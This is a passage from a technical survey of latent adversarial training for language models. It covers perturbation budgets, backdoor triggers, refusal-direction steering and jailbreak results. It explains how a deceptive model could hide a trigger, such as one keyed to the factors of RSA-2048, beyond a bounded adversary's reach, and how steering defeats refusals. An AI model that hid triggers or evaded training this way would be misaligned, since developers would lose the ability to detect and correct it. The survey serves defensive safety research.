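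Whitening is also consistent with the attack that penalizes improbable states. If activations followed a Gaussian distribution with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$, then $\log p(h)$ would equal $-\tfrac{1}{2}(h-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(h-\mu)$ plus a constant. The first term is minus half the squared whitened distance from the mean. LAT instead measures whitened distance from the current activation, so an activation already two standard deviations from the mean can move to three with a perturbation budget of one.

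Sheshadri and colleagues tried whitening in one experiment, where they trained Llama-2-7B-chat to forget the Harry Potter books. They argue that a round ball is unnatural for activations, which vary more in some directions than in others. They fitted the whitening to activations from Harry Potter text and from generic rewrites of it, hoping that the adversary would work on coherent features related to the books. They also switched to low-rank adapters, which restrict training to a small set of added weights. The table shows the results with and without LAT for both set-ups. MMLU is a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, on which higher is better. The other columns give the model's familiarity with Harry Potter, as graded by GPT-4, for prompts in Spanish, with a jailbreak, with a summary of the series, or with the first lines of the first book; lower is better.

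| Set-up | MMLU | Spanish | Jailbreak | Summary | Text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ball, without LAT | 0.456 | 0.038 | 0.066 | 0.116 | 0.032 |
| Ordinary ball, with LAT | 0.439 | 0.012 | 0.034 | 0.039 | 0.028 |
| Whitening and adapters, without LAT | 0.432 | 0.043 | 0.052 | 0.130 | 0.095 |
| Whitening and adapters, with LAT | 0.440 | 0.035 | 0.050 | 0.119 | 0.083 |

Sheshadri and colleagues conclude that scaling weakens unlearning but gives a better trade-off with general performance. Unlearning was clearly weaker, since LAT cut the summary score by two-thirds with the ordinary ball and by less than a tenth with whitening and adapters. The better trade-off is more doubtful. LAT lowered MMLU by 1.7 points with the ordinary ball and raised it by 0.8 with whitening and adapters, but the two models trained with LAT ended up with almost the same score, 0.439 and 0.440. LAT appears to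 raise MMLU in the second setup only because the model without LAT scored lower there, 0.432 instead of 0.456. Whitening can't have caused that drop, because a model trained without LAT has no perturbation to whiten. The adapters are the likely cause, and they may also have limited how much the model could learn from the adversary. The experiment is therefore very weak evidence for or against whitening.

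### Learned models of typical states

Whitening assumes that typical activations fill an ellipsoid. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) gives a case in which they follow a curve. The experimenters steered a language model towards a chosen next-token distribution. They considered activations for distributions with means between 300 and 700 and a spread of 100. Adding the vector from the centre of one group of activations to the centre of another took the predictions far from any of these distributions. Moving along a smooth curve through the activations kept the predictions much closer to the target.

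For example, if typical states lie on a circle of radius 1, the midpoint between two states a quarter-turn apart is only 0.71 from the centre, so it is not typical, but an ellipsoid drawn around the circle still contains it. The experimenters could fit a curve because they knew which quantity they were varying, but an adversary looking for unforeseen failures has no such curve to follow.

Luo and colleagues trained a diffusion model, which assumes no particular shape for the distribution of activations. It learns to turn random noise into realistic samples by removing the noise in small steps. To bring an altered activation back among the typical ones, they mix it half and half with noise and use the model to remove the noise in about 20 steps. The added noise destroys fine detail, and the model replaces it with detail typical of real activations.

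The correction barely changes real activations, as a good one should. When Luo and colleagues ran unaltered activations of Llama-8B through it, the language model's loss rose by 0.05, compared with 0.20 for a sparse autoencoder, a common tool that rebuilds activations from a small number of features. On steered activations, the correction improved fluency at the same strength of effect in all three kinds of steering they tried. One of these pushed the chat version of the model towards personas, including an evil one. In their example, text steered at a strength of 3 with the correction was as fluent as text steered at 2 without it. The model expressed the persona more strongly at equal fluency with the correction, so bad behaviour can evidently survive the return to typical states. A latent adversary restricted to such states would probably still find failures to train against.

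Luo and colleagues, however, tested steering, not adversarial training. Their steering vectors were often as long as the activation itself, or longer. A PGD perturbation may be much shorter and depend on exactly the fine detail that the noise destroys, in which case the correction would erase the attack. Correcting the state after every PGD step would also add a lot of computation. The diffusion model for Llama-8B has 3.4 billion parameters, so each 20-step correction would take very roughly as much computation as eight forward passes through Llama-8B. The diffusion model also handles each token position separately, so it can reject a vector that is odd by itself but not a sequence of ordinary vectors that no single text would produce together.

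The fit is also imperfect. Luo and colleagues compared 50,000 generated activations with 50,000 real ones using the Fréchet distance, which is lower when two sets of samples are more alike. The distance was 5.93 for Llama-8B, compared with 2.60 between two sets of real activations. Larger diffusion models did better on the smaller Llama in the study, so more computation should reduce this part of the problem.

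### Rare triggers

The main objection to all of these constraints is that they may exclude the state that a rare trigger produces. Fitting the training data more closely doesn't solve this, because the data may not contain the trigger. For example, a trigger could be the factors of RSA-2048, which don't appear on any of the web pages that Luo and colleagues trained on.

Suppose the quiet activation in the whitening example is the RSA-2048 switch, with its standard deviation of 0.1, and that seeing the factors would set it to 5. An ordinary budget of 5 is enough to reach that value. A whitened budget would have to be 50, which would also allow shifts of 500 in the loud activation. Weighting by probability does no better if the probabilities come from past text. A bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.1 makes the density at 5 about $10^{543}$ times lower than at its centre, yet Hubinger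 thinks someone will probably publish the factors eventually. The formula requires probabilities in deployment, but a developer only has samples from before it.

A defender of plausibility constraints can reply that dangerous failures reuse parts of the network that ordinary inputs also use. Gradient descent builds competence only in parts that do something during training, so a model that causes harm competently must be relying on those parts. The trigger combines them in a new way. For example, the mechanisms for deceiving people that the model uses when it writes a villain might run while it answers a question about the weather. This seems right for many jailbreaks, but less so for a backdoor whose trigger sets off a behaviour the model shows at no other time.

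Clipping each neuron to its usual range still allows new combinations of familiar values, and so, to a lesser extent, does whitening. An accurate generative model of which activations occur together would exclude those combinations. If rare triggers work through new combinations, a more accurate model makes the adversary worse at finding them, and the cruder constraints may be better.

Developers can also fit the constraint to more relevant data. Sheshadri and colleagues computed their whitening partly from Harry Potter text, which they wanted the model to forget, so directions that vary with Harry Potter content counted as normal. This works when the developer knows what the failure looks like. It doesn't help with an unknown trigger, because a developer who had text containing the trigger could simply train on that text.

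Developers could also keep the implausible states but require only acceptable behaviour in them, while still requiring the good answer in plausible ones. Jermyn suggests starting with many constraints on the adversary and relaxing them as the model improves. He expects it to be easy to tell when the adversary has too much freedom, because the model would do badly despite training, and he thinks developers could find suitable constraints on small models first.

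One commenter on *some thoughts about deceptive mesaoptimization*, a LessWrong post about models that hide their real aims, suggested giving the adversary a limited ability to edit the model's internals, on the assumption that a model with good aims is harder to turn bad than a deceptive one. The commenter noted that this could wrongly flag useful abilities, such as predicting what a hostile opponent will do. Another pointed out that a model could disguise its check for the factors of RSA-2048 so thoroughly that only an arbitrarily large change would make the check pass. An adversary with any limit on the size or plausibility of its changes would miss such a model.

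Training against a failure is wasted effort if no input can trigger it. To avoid this, one could require the adversary to prove that a triggering input exists. A trigger that requires the factors of RSA-2048 passes this test, because mathematicians know that the number has factors, though nobody has found them. But a model could wait instead for a text whose SHA-512 hash is all zeros. (SHA-512 turns any text into 512 bits that look random.) Such a text almost certainly exists, but nobody has proved that it does, so the adversary would have to ignore the trigger.

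In 2019, Hubinger gave the similar example of a model that misbehaves when its input contains a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers. At the time, nobody could show that such an input existed.

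## The case for setting the budget by experiment

Plausibility constraints and the containment argument both depend on knowing which states a model can reach, and nobody has a good description of those states. Most researchers who use LAT instead sweep the budget ε, trying several values and keeping the one that best balances robustness and utility. Casper and colleagues did this because they saw no easy method for selecting ε "in a principled way". They also found LAT less predictable and harder to configure than ordinary adversarial training.

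The argument for a sweep is that the perturbation is only a proxy for unknown inputs, so ε doesn't have to correspond to any property of real inputs. Suppose a model trained at a budget of 6 resists real jailbreaks better than one trained at 2 and answers ordinary questions equally well. A developer has reason to prefer 6, whether or not any text produces the states that the adversary used.

### How a sweep picks a budget

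Casper and colleagues varied the budget ε between training runs and tested several checkpoints (copies of the model saved partway through) from each run for utility and robustness. They then found the Pareto frontier, the set of models that no other model beats on one score without losing on the other. They compared LAT with other methods by the area under this frontier, so the comparison didn't depend on a single choice of ε.

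Someone who wants to release a model does have to commit. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* uses a workable rule for a different defence, one that adjusts activations while the model is in use. Applied to LAT's budget, the rule is

$$\varepsilon^* = \arg\max_{\varepsilon}\; R(\varepsilon) \quad \text{subject to} \quad U_k^{\text{before}} - U_k(\varepsilon) \le v \;\text{ for every } k$$

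where $R$ is robustness to a set of test attacks, $U_k$ is the $k$-th measure of utility, and $v$ is the largest loss the developer will accept on any of them. Suppose budgets of 2, 6 and 12 cost 0.5, 1.5 and 6 points of MMLU and leave attack success rates of 20%, 5% and 3%. (These numbers are invented.) A developer who accepts a loss of 2 points picks 6, and one who accepts only 1 point picks 2. The developer still has to make a judgement, but about points on a test, which is much easier than judging the length of a vector.

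The strength of the training depends on the number of steps as well as the budget. Merzouk, Smyth and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits*, trained models to disagree with 66 statements such as "I insult people" while a latent adversary pushed them to agree. They stopped at step 30 because utility began to fall after that. They also stopped their standard LAT model when its utility began to fall, and note that this left it easier to attack than the original LAT models. A budget of 6 for 30 steps is therefore a different treatment from a budget of 6 for 100 steps, and a sweep over ε alone doesn't test the number of steps.

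At the scale of published experiments, training takes little enough compute to repeat. Every run by Sheshadri and colleagues took less than 12 hours, and nearly all used a single GPU. Testing is often harder. Xhonneux and colleagues measured robustness on only 40 requests from HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests, because attacks such as GCG take so much computation. With 40 requests, each successful attack adds 2.5 points to the success rate, and a true rate of 10% has a standard error of nearly 5 points. Two successes at one budget and five at another would therefore be weak evidence that the first is better. Picking the best of several noisy scores also makes the winner look better than it is. Xhonneux and colleagues acknowledge that a more exhaustive search might find better trade-offs.

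The utility measures need as much care as the attacks. Merzouk and colleagues point out that ordinary benchmarks cannot distinguish a safer model from one that has become reluctant to answer. On a set of harmless requests that sound harmful, their starting model refused 53% and a LAT model refused 99%. A sweep that measured utility only with multiple-choice questions could miss such a change.

### The published budgets

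Xhonneux and colleagues set ε relative to the average length of the model's token embeddings. They used 0.1 for Gemma and Phi-3-mini, 0.075 for Zephyr-7B, and 0.05 for Mistral-7B and Llama2-7B. A budget of 0.05 lets the adversary move each token's embedding by up to 5% of the average length.

Sheshadri and colleagues ran a new sweep for every experiment. Later work often adopts their method of using several evenly spaced layers, each with its own bound, but fixes the value of the bound. Merzouk and colleagues use 6, as does *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators*, which compares LAT with other defences. Duddu and He (2026) use 2 in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*. They run a language model on secure hardware over several parties' private documents, and apply LAT to stop it repeating sensitive text word for word. They used one configuration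 for all three of their applications.

| Work | Where the adversary acts | Budget | PGD steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xhonneux and colleagues | Token embeddings | 0.05 to 0.1 of the average embedding length | 10 |
| *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* | Embeddings and layers 8, 16 and 24 | 6 | 16 |
| Merzouk and colleagues | Embeddings and layers 8, 16, 24 and 30 | 6 | 16 |
| Duddu and He | Hidden activations | 2 | 8 |

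It would be a mistake to conclude that Duddu and He's adversary is a third as strong as Merzouk and colleagues'. One thing missing from the comparison is what the bound covers. Xhonneux and colleagues bound the change to each token separately. Sheshadri and colleagues write the constraint as $\|\delta_i\|_2 \le \varepsilon$, where $\delta_i$ is an array with one row for each token, and this notation fits a bound on each row as well as a bound on the whole array. If the bound applies to each of $T$ tokens, the total length can reach

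$$\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_{t=1}^{T} \varepsilon^2} = \varepsilon\sqrt{T}$$

A per-token bound of 6 on a 100-token prompt allows a total change of 6 × √100 = 60. If 6 is instead the limit for the whole prompt and the adversary spreads the change evenly, each token moves by only 0.6. A bound of 6 can therefore differ tenfold in strength on a 100-token prompt, and by more on a longer one. The total also depends on which tokens the adversary can alter. He and colleagues let it alter only the last 20, so a per-token bound of 6 would allow a total of about 27, however long the prompt was.

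The typical length of an activation also matters. A change of 6 is large for a vector of length 10 and minor for one of length 100. The residual stream usually gets longer with depth, since each layer adds to it, so using one bound at the embeddings and at layers 8, 16 and 24 probably allows a much larger relative change at the start of the network than near the end. If token embeddings had an average length of 1 (again an invented figure), a per-token bound of 6 would be 120 times the bound that Xhonneux and colleagues chose for Llama2-7B, and the adversary could replace every token's embedding outright.

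Setting ε as a share of the typical length removes this problem, and Casper and colleagues did so when they compared layers. But it does not make budgets equally strong. Zephyr-7B is a fine-tuned version of Mistral-7B, so the two models' embeddings are probably similar, yet Xhonneux and colleagues gave Zephyr a relative budget 1.5 times as large as Mistral's. Perhaps the best ε depends on how a model was fine-tuned as well as on its geometry. The difference could also be noise, since there were only 40 test requests.

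### Choosing the layers

A budget is specific to a layer because later layers transform whatever the adversary adds. A perturbation of a given length at layer 4 of a 32-layer model passes through 28 more layers, any of which may amplify or cancel it. Casper and colleagues chose layer 3 for their text classifier by comparing layers over three training runs each, and most early layers did fairly well.

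Sheshadri and colleagues trained a model to forget hazardous biology and cybersecurity knowledge. They started from an unlearning method called RMU, which trains the activations at one chosen layer to match a random vector whenever the text concerns the unwanted subject. When the adversary attacked two layers before the chosen one, they had to use a smaller ε, because with a larger one the model failed to unlearn. They got the best results by attacking the layer just before the chosen one. A theory of plausible states would not obviously have predicted these results, but a sweep revealed them quickly.

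Attacking several layers, as in the experiments on defending against jailbreaks and backdoors, reduces the risk of choosing a bad one. The backdoor experiments used layers 4, 12, 20 and 28. He et al. offer some guidance on which layers to choose. When they compared places to put a small trained correction to the activations, late layers were generally ineffective. The neurons that mattered most for generating attacks were also mostly in early and middle layers. These experiments were on classifiers, so chat models may differ.

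### Budgets that change during training

In *Latent Adversarial Training*, Jermyn proposes loosening the limits on the adversary as the model improves. This amounts to a schedule for ε, where the developer keeps raising the budget until the model can no longer resist the attacks. He expects an overpowered adversary to be easy to notice, and RMU's failure to unlearn when the budget is too large supports this.

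His hope that limits found on small models would carry over to large ones rests on the intuition that an adversary which hijacks a model by doing something extreme does so in much the same way at any size. Merzouk and colleagues provide a partial test. They tuned their settings on Qwen3-8B and reused them on Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B. On Llama the method did about as well as standard LAT against jailbreaks, and on Mistral it cut attack success by 82% on average. However, they used 8 training steps on Mistral and 30 on Qwen. All three models are also about the same size, so the result supports transfer between model families but is only weak evidence of transfer to larger models.

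Xhonneux and colleagues used smaller relative budgets for larger models, with 0.1 for models of 2 and 3.8 billion parameters and between 0.05 and 0.075 for models of 7 billion. Five models with different training histories are too few to establish a trend, but the difference is a reason not to assume that a budget carries over unchanged from one model size to another. Sheshadri and colleagues trained only models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* also tested LAT only on small open models, so neither paper shows what budget would suit a leading laboratory's largest models.

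The best evidence for raising the budget gradually comes from image classifiers. In *Robust Fine-Tuning from Non-Robust Pretrained Models*, Ngnawé, Heuillet and colleagues (2025) took networks with no adversarial training and fine-tuned them on new tasks under pixel attacks. With a fixed budget that let each pixel change by up to 4 steps out of 255, the networks didn't start learning until around epoch 25 (the 25th pass through the data) on car photographs and after epoch 30 on aircraft. Ordinary fine-tuning made progress from the first epoch. Longer delays went with lower final accuracy.

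Their remedy, Epsilon-Scheduling, keeps the budget at zero for the early epochs and then raises it in a straight line to the target. On the aircraft task, one vision transformer went from 6.4% accuracy on unaltered images to 58.6%, and from 2.8% to 13.2% on attacked ones. The gains were not uniform. On a task of telling dog breeds apart, another network gained 11 points on unaltered images and lost 2.6 on attacked ones. To weigh such cases, Ngnawé and colleagues average accuracy over every attack strength up to the target $\varepsilon_g$:

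$$\frac{1}{\varepsilon_g}\int_0^{\varepsilon_g} \text{Acc}_{\varepsilon}\, d\varepsilon$$

By this measure, the schedule also did better on the dog task, 48.5% against 44.2%. The measure would suit LAT sweeps, which otherwise tend to favor models that perform well at one arbitrary strength.

The lesson may apply only weakly here, because those networks had to learn a new task while under attack, whereas a chat model can usually answer questions and refuse harmful requests before LAT begins. The schedule might matter more for unlearning, where the model has to learn a new behaviour under attack.

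Another approach is to stop fixing the length at all. Fu and Barez (2025), in *Same Question, Different Words*, wanted models to answer equally well however a user phrases a question. Their adversary makes the perturbation as long as it can while keeping the model's loss on the correct answer close to its original value:

$$\max_{\delta}\; \|\delta\| \quad \text{subject to} \quad |L_\delta - L_0| \le \kappa$$

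Here $L_0$ is the loss without the perturbation, $L_\delta$ is the loss with it, and $\kappa$ is the permitted difference. A penalty weight enforces this limit by rising when the difference exceeds $\kappa$ and falling when it is smaller, so the perturbation's length adjusts to each prompt. Because $\kappa$ is in units of loss, it means the same thing at every layer. On the worst of ten paraphrases of each question, a grader preferred the model's answer to GPT-4's more often after this training than after ordinary fine-tuning, by 0.5 to 4 points.

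LAT for safety could not adopt this constraint unchanged, because the adversary succeeds by making the good answer unlikely, and a cap on that answer's loss prevents this. LAT would need to limit something else, perhaps how much the adversary can reduce the model's ability to summarise the request it was given.

Fu and Barez also measured the distances between paraphrases of the same request in Llama-2-13b, using the last token's activation halfway through the network. The paraphrase that got the worst answer tended to be farther from the original than paraphrases usually are from each other, and this distance correlated moderately (0.36) with the loss of quality. Distances like these could serve as a unit for ε. An ε smaller than the typical distance between two paraphrases of a request is too small to simulate rewording.

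### The objection from known attacks

A sweep calibrates the budget only against the attacks used to score it. If a model has a hidden trigger that none of the test attacks contains, a larger budget might remove the trigger without improving the robustness score, while any loss of utility would still be measured. If the known attacks give similar scores at budgets of 2 and 20, 2 will look better. A sweep is therefore likely to set the budget too low for unforeseen failures.

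Casper and colleagues found that training against a known attack can make a model less robust to unknown ones. In a series of runs, they trained an image classifier against small pixel changes to its input images, then tested it on 18 other kinds of attack. In most runs, most checkpoints were less robust to the other attacks than the classifier had been before this training. A developer who tested only pixel attacks would probably have recorded an improvement and kept the setting.

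The result was milder in language models. After LAT, none of six standard attacks succeeded more than 7% of the time on average against Sheshadri and colleagues' Llama-3-8B model. The researchers still found prompts by hand that got past it, though they describe this as relatively difficult.

Merzouk and colleagues add that LAT methods typically train on refusals to the same categories of harm that the tests cover. Xhonneux and colleagues, for example, took both their training behaviours and their test requests from HarmBench. The personality statements never mention harmful requests, so they avoid that overlap, but Merzouk and colleagues still used HarmBench scores to choose between versions of their method.

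A careful sweep scores the model on attacks it never trained on, but an attack stops being unseen once a researcher uses its score to choose a setting. Casper and colleagues tested on held-out attacks and planted backdoors, and they left two pixel-based methods out of their image tests because these were too close to the training attack. However, they compared layers of the text classifier on the same human-written attacks that they used to compare LAT with embedding-space training. Embedding-space training has no layer to choose, so part of LAT's advantage of about 1% on that task may come from having had more settings to pick from.

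A stricter procedure would use one group of attacks for training, another for choosing ε and the layers, and a third that nobody uses until the settings are final. Planted backdoors suit the third group well, because the tester knows the trigger and can keep it from whoever does the tuning.

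## Whether text can reach the states the adversary uses

A developer who sweeps the budget can ignore which activations a text could produce, but the other two views depend on this. Mishra and colleagues studied the question for activation steering, which can, for example, stop a model from refusing requests. Steering is simpler than a LAT attack because it adds the same vector at every token position, whereas PGD finds a separate vector for each position.

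### Why a steered activation almost surely has no prompt

The number of prompts is finite, so the activations that text can reach are isolated points that take up no volume in the space of all vectors. Adding a random vector from a continuous distribution, such as a Gaussian, therefore has zero probability of moving an activation exactly onto one of these points.

Developers usually compute steering vectors rather than drawing them at random. They take the average activation over one set of prompts, such as harmful requests, and subtract the average over another, such as harmless ones. Because this difference-of-means vector is built from reachable activations, adding it to a reachable activation might give another. If each set contains a single prompt, $x$ in one and $y$ in the other, the vector is $f(x) - f(y)$, and adding it to the last activation of $y$ gives exactly the last activation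 of $x$.

To rule out such coincidences, Mishra and colleagues build on a result by Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*. Injective means that two different prompts never give the same activation at their last tokens. Nikolaou and colleagues prove that this holds almost surely, i.e. with probability one over the random weights from which training starts. For two prompts $s$ and $s'$, they treat the squared distance between the activations $r$ as a function of the weights $\theta$:

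$$h(\theta) = \|r(s;\theta) - r(s';\theta)\|^2$$

A transformer consists of smooth operations, so $h$ is real-analytic, meaning it equals its own Taylor series around every point. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume. Nikolaou and colleagues construct one setting of the weights that gives the two prompts different activations, so $h$ is not zero everywhere, and random starting weights fall outside the set where it is zero. They also show that gradient descent does not move the weights into that set. When they compared the last activations of 100,000 real prompts, about five billion pairs, no two were identical in any model or layer.

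Mishra and colleagues put the steering vector $v$ into the same function:

$$g(\theta) = \|r(s';\theta) - (\tilde{r}(s;\theta) + v(\theta))\|^2$$

Here $\tilde{r}(s)$ is the activation of the steered prompt just before the vector is added. When $v = 0$, $g$ equals $h$, so injectivity shows that $g$ isn't zero everywhere, which is enough for the case of random vectors. A difference-of-means vector is a weighted sum of the model's own activations, so $g$ is still real-analytic, and Mishra and colleagues construct weights at which it is not zero. They require at least two prompts in each set, which rules out the coincidence with $x$ and $y$, and they assume that no position holds the same token in every prompt of a set. Chat prompts usually break this assumption because they begin with the same formatting tokens, but the proof seems to need only a weaker assumption.

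An attacker could also deliberately choose a vector that makes a steered activation match that of another prompt. Mishra and colleagues prove that the match almost surely ends at the next token, because the same vector would have to produce a second match there. This theorem does not cover a latent adversary, which can choose a new vector at every position. With a large enough budget, it could set $\delta = f(x') - f(x)$ and copy the activations of any prompt $x'$ of the same length. Nothing in PGD makes it stop exactly at such a point, though, so its states almost surely match no prompt either.

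The theorems assume exact arithmetic, but real models round their numbers. An activation of 4,096 numbers at 16 bits each holds 65,536 bits, while a token from a vocabulary of 128,000 carries about 17. There are therefore more prompts of 4,000 tokens than possible activations at one position, so some of those prompts must share an activation there. Across all positions, there are enough possible activations that every prompt could have its own set, because each extra token adds about 17 bits to the text and 65,536 bits to the activations. Mishra and colleagues leave rounding out of their theory, but they repeated their main tests on a Llama model compressed to 4-bit numbers and got similar results.

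Unreachable states exist only because text consists of discrete tokens. Jiang and Haghtalab (2025), in *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks*, prove that a GPT-style transformer can produce any activations at all if someone may choose the input vectors freely. In such a model, each part of a layer computes $y = x + F(\text{LN}(x))$, where LN rescales its input to a bounded length. The term $F(\text{LN}(x))$ therefore never exceeds some fixed length $M$. To get a chosen output $y$, one needs an $x$ that satisfies

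$$x = y - F(\text{LN}(x))$$

The right side always has length at most $\|y\| + M$, so it maps a ball of slightly larger radius into itself. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that a continuous function that does this maps some point to itself, and that point is the required $x$. Repeating the argument for each part of each layer covers the whole network.

Casper and colleagues' remark that a network's layers are not surjective therefore holds for text but not for GPT-style models that accept arbitrary input vectors. An embedding-space adversary with an unlimited budget could reach every state that an adversary deeper in the network could. With a limited budget it may not, because the required input vectors could have very large norms. Jiang and Haghtalab point out that their theorem does not carry over to prompts. The theorem also fails when the model's output vector must serve as its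 next input, because the next output can then differ from that vector by only a bounded amount.

### Searching for a matching prompt

Mishra and colleagues also looked for matching prompts, using chat versions of Llama-3.2-1B, Qwen-2.5-0.5B and Gemma-3-1B. They steered these models by removing the direction associated with refusal or by adding a vector that gives the model an evil persona, with ten test prompts for each.

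Their main tool was SipIt, Nikolaou and colleagues' algorithm for recovering a prompt from its activations. SipIt tries every token in the vocabulary at the first position, keeps the one whose activation matches, and moves on to the next position. It recovered the original prompts from ordinary activations, but on steered activations it failed at the first token for every model and prompt, because no token came close to a match.

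Mishra and colleagues then made SipIt accept the nearest token at each position, however far away it was. This usually rebuilt the original prompt exactly, and otherwise changed only a few tokens. The model answered the rebuilt prompts normally, without the steered behaviour. Even strong steering did not bring the activations closer to those of other tokens.

Steering therefore changed the model's behaviour without bringing its activations nearer to those of any other prompt that SipIt could consider. Nikolaou and colleagues also prove that SipIt still recovers the original prompt if every activation moves by less than $\Delta/2$, where $\Delta$ is the smallest distance between the activations that any two candidate tokens would give after the same earlier text.

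SipIt is limited to prompts of the same length as the original, but jailbreaks are often longer. To test longer prompts, Mishra and colleagues put up to 64 harmful questions before the test question, each followed by the steered model's answer. Many such examples can make a model comply, so this seemed a likely way to imitate steering. The researchers then compared the activations on the test question and its answer with those of the steered model.

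On Llama, the activations were closest to the steered ones with no examples, and the distance grew with the number of examples. This happened even though the model often stopped refusing at 32 or 64 examples. On the other two models, the distance rose only slightly. The success rate is also a rough measure, because it counts any reply without a standard refusal phrase as a success. For example, after 64 examples, one reply to a request for a hacking program instead described a social media program to promote a secure network.

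Mishra and colleagues also tried three other methods in preliminary tests: an automatic prompt optimiser, trained input vectors that correspond to no real token, and an instruction to copy the steered answer word for word. None reproduced the steered activations. They acknowledge that these searches cover a tiny part of the space of prompts, so the case against an exact match rests on the proof.

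### Near matches and equal behaviour

The theorem excludes tiny perturbations as well as huge ones, so it cannot help anyone choose a budget. Adding a millionth to a single activation almost surely gives a state that no prompt produces, yet nobody would call that change unrealistic. Small budgets even do worse than large ones by the standard of exact reachability, because a very small ball around a prompt's activation contains no other reachable point, while a larger ball may contain some. Nikolaou and colleagues found that the last-token activations of the two closest prompts in their sample were 0.129 apart in the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B. An adversary with a budget of 6 at that layer could turn one of these activations into the other.

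A more useful measure is the distance from the adversary's state $h$ to the nearest reachable one:

$$d(h) = \min_{x'} \|h - f(x')\|$$

Suppose that at $h$ the harmful answer's logit is 8 higher than the safe one's, and that this gap changes by at most 2 per unit of distance. Any prompt whose activations are less than 4 from $h$ then also favors the harmful answer, so if such a prompt exists, the failure can occur on real text. If the nearest prompt is 40 away, the failure at $h$ is weak evidence about real prompts. Mishra and colleagues leave the question of near matches to future work. Their nearest-token test partly answers it for steering, since among prompts of the same length, the nearest was usually the original, which behaves well.

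But a text can cause the same failure through different activations. When Mishra and colleagues told Llama to copy a steered answer, it did so word for word, but its activations still did not match the steered ones. They sometimes describe their result as showing that no real prompt produces the steered behaviour, but their proof concerns only activations. Many activations lead to the same output token, so a prompt may still produce the behaviour without matching the steered activations.

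Interpretability research, which tries to explain what a network's internals do, has a similar problem. Researchers often change an activation and infer its role from the effect. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, found that three common methods for doing this push activations away from those the model normally has. Swapping a single value between two ordinary activations can be enough. If typical activations fill a disc of radius 1, then (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both on its edge, but combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the disc, 1.41 from the centre.

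Grant and colleagues call such a departure harmless if it has no effect on what the later layers do. A shift $v$ is harmless for the later computation $\psi$ if

$$\psi(x + v) = \psi(x) \quad \text{for every activation } x \text{ of interest.}$$

An off-manifold shift is called pernicious if it activates a hidden pathway, a part of the network that normal activations leave idle, or changes behaviour in a way the experimenter hasn't checked. PGD looks for changes that alter the output, so it avoids harmless shifts by design. Hidden pathways are harder to judge in LAT than in interpretability, because LAT is supposed to find some of them, such as a switch that responds to the factors of RSA-2048. Whether a hidden pathway matters for LAT depends on whether some input could activate it, and the distance from typical activations does not settle that. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) describes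 the same obstacle for interpretability, noting that nobody knows, in a real network, which interventions succeed for the right reason.

Going from text to perturbations is simpler than the reverse, because every change to a prompt also changes the activations. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) studies instructions that a developer adds to a prompt. It represents their effect as a vector added to the activations of each later token, then tries to replace these vectors with simpler functions. A jailbreak that puts text before a request likewise shifts the request's activations. A latent adversary can imitate part of that effect without adding tokens, but when the text is present, later layers can also attend to it directly. The lengths of these shifts, like the distances between paraphrases, could serve as a unit for the adversary's budget.

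### A text attack and a steering attack on the same model

In one experiment, Mishra and colleagues gave 572 harmful requests to Llama-3-8B-Instruct and to a version of it that had gone through LAT. They used a text attack, which forced the reply to begin with a word that usually opens a helpful answer, and a steering attack, which removed the refusal direction from the activations.

Without any attack, the original model complied with 3.8% of the requests. The text attack raised this to 92.8% and steering to 99%. The LAT model complied with none of the requests, with or without the text attack, but steering still succeeded 91% of the time.

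The 0% gives some support to using a free adversary. The adversary in LAT works with states that almost surely match no prompt, and the training still stopped a text attack. The 91% is not much of a problem for this view, since resistance to tampering was never the goal. But it does rule out the containment argument for any set that includes the steered states, because this model still behaves badly there.

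Someone who wants the adversary limited to plausible states could take the 91% as a reason not to raise the budget. No prompt exactly produces the states where the remaining failures occur, so removing those failures might reduce capability for little benefit. This argument assumes that no jailbreak comes close to those states. If a new kind of prompt suppressed the refusal direction as steering does, the remaining failures would matter.

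The budget a developer's sweep selects depends on the test used to score it. Once the text attack's success rate reaches 0%, a sweep scored on that attack has nothing left to improve, while one scored on steering would keep favoring larger budgets. The steering score matters for open models because anyone who downloads the weights can steer the model. It matters much less to a company that offers only a chat window.

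These figures don't show that LAT failed inside its own budget, because the steering attack acts on the reply as well as the prompt and did not have to stay within the limit used in training. The measure of success also favors the attacker, as it did in the test with examples. By this measure, the unmodified Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct complied with 39.7% of the harmful requests under no attack, so some of the steering successes are probably replies that merely lack a refusal phrase. Testing one LAT model at one setting also cannot show how either score changes with the budget.

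### Image classifiers, 2018 to 2022

Image classification researchers had already asked whether robustness in unrealistic states carries over to realistic ones. In their field, "manifold" means the set of natural-looking images. For *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018) built a data set whose manifold they knew exactly. It contained letters from 1,000 fonts, randomly shifted, sheared, scaled and rotated. Changing one of these settings gives another natural image, but changing the pixels freely usually does not.

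Stutz and colleagues found that ordinary adversarial images leave the manifold almost at a right angle. The nearest natural image to an attacked one was almost always the original, much as the nearest prompt to a steered activation was usually the original prompt. They also found on-manifold adversarial images, which look natural and still fool the classifier, by changing the settings that generate an image instead of its pixels. These were significantly harder to find. More training data made classifiers more robust to them, but barely affected robustness to ordinary pixel attacks.

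Lin, Lau and colleagues (2020), in *Dual Manifold Adversarial Robustness*, tested the same contrast on photographs. They trained an image generator on part of ImageNet, a large photo collection, and replaced each photo with the closest image the generator could produce, so every image in the new data set lay exactly on a known manifold. They then trained classifiers against pixel changes, changes to the generator's internal code, or both. Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples*, ran similar experiments on handwritten digits (MNIST) and small colour photographs (CIFAR-10). The table gives the share of attacked images that each classifier got right.

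| Data | Training attack | Pixel attack | On-manifold attack |
|---|---|---|---|
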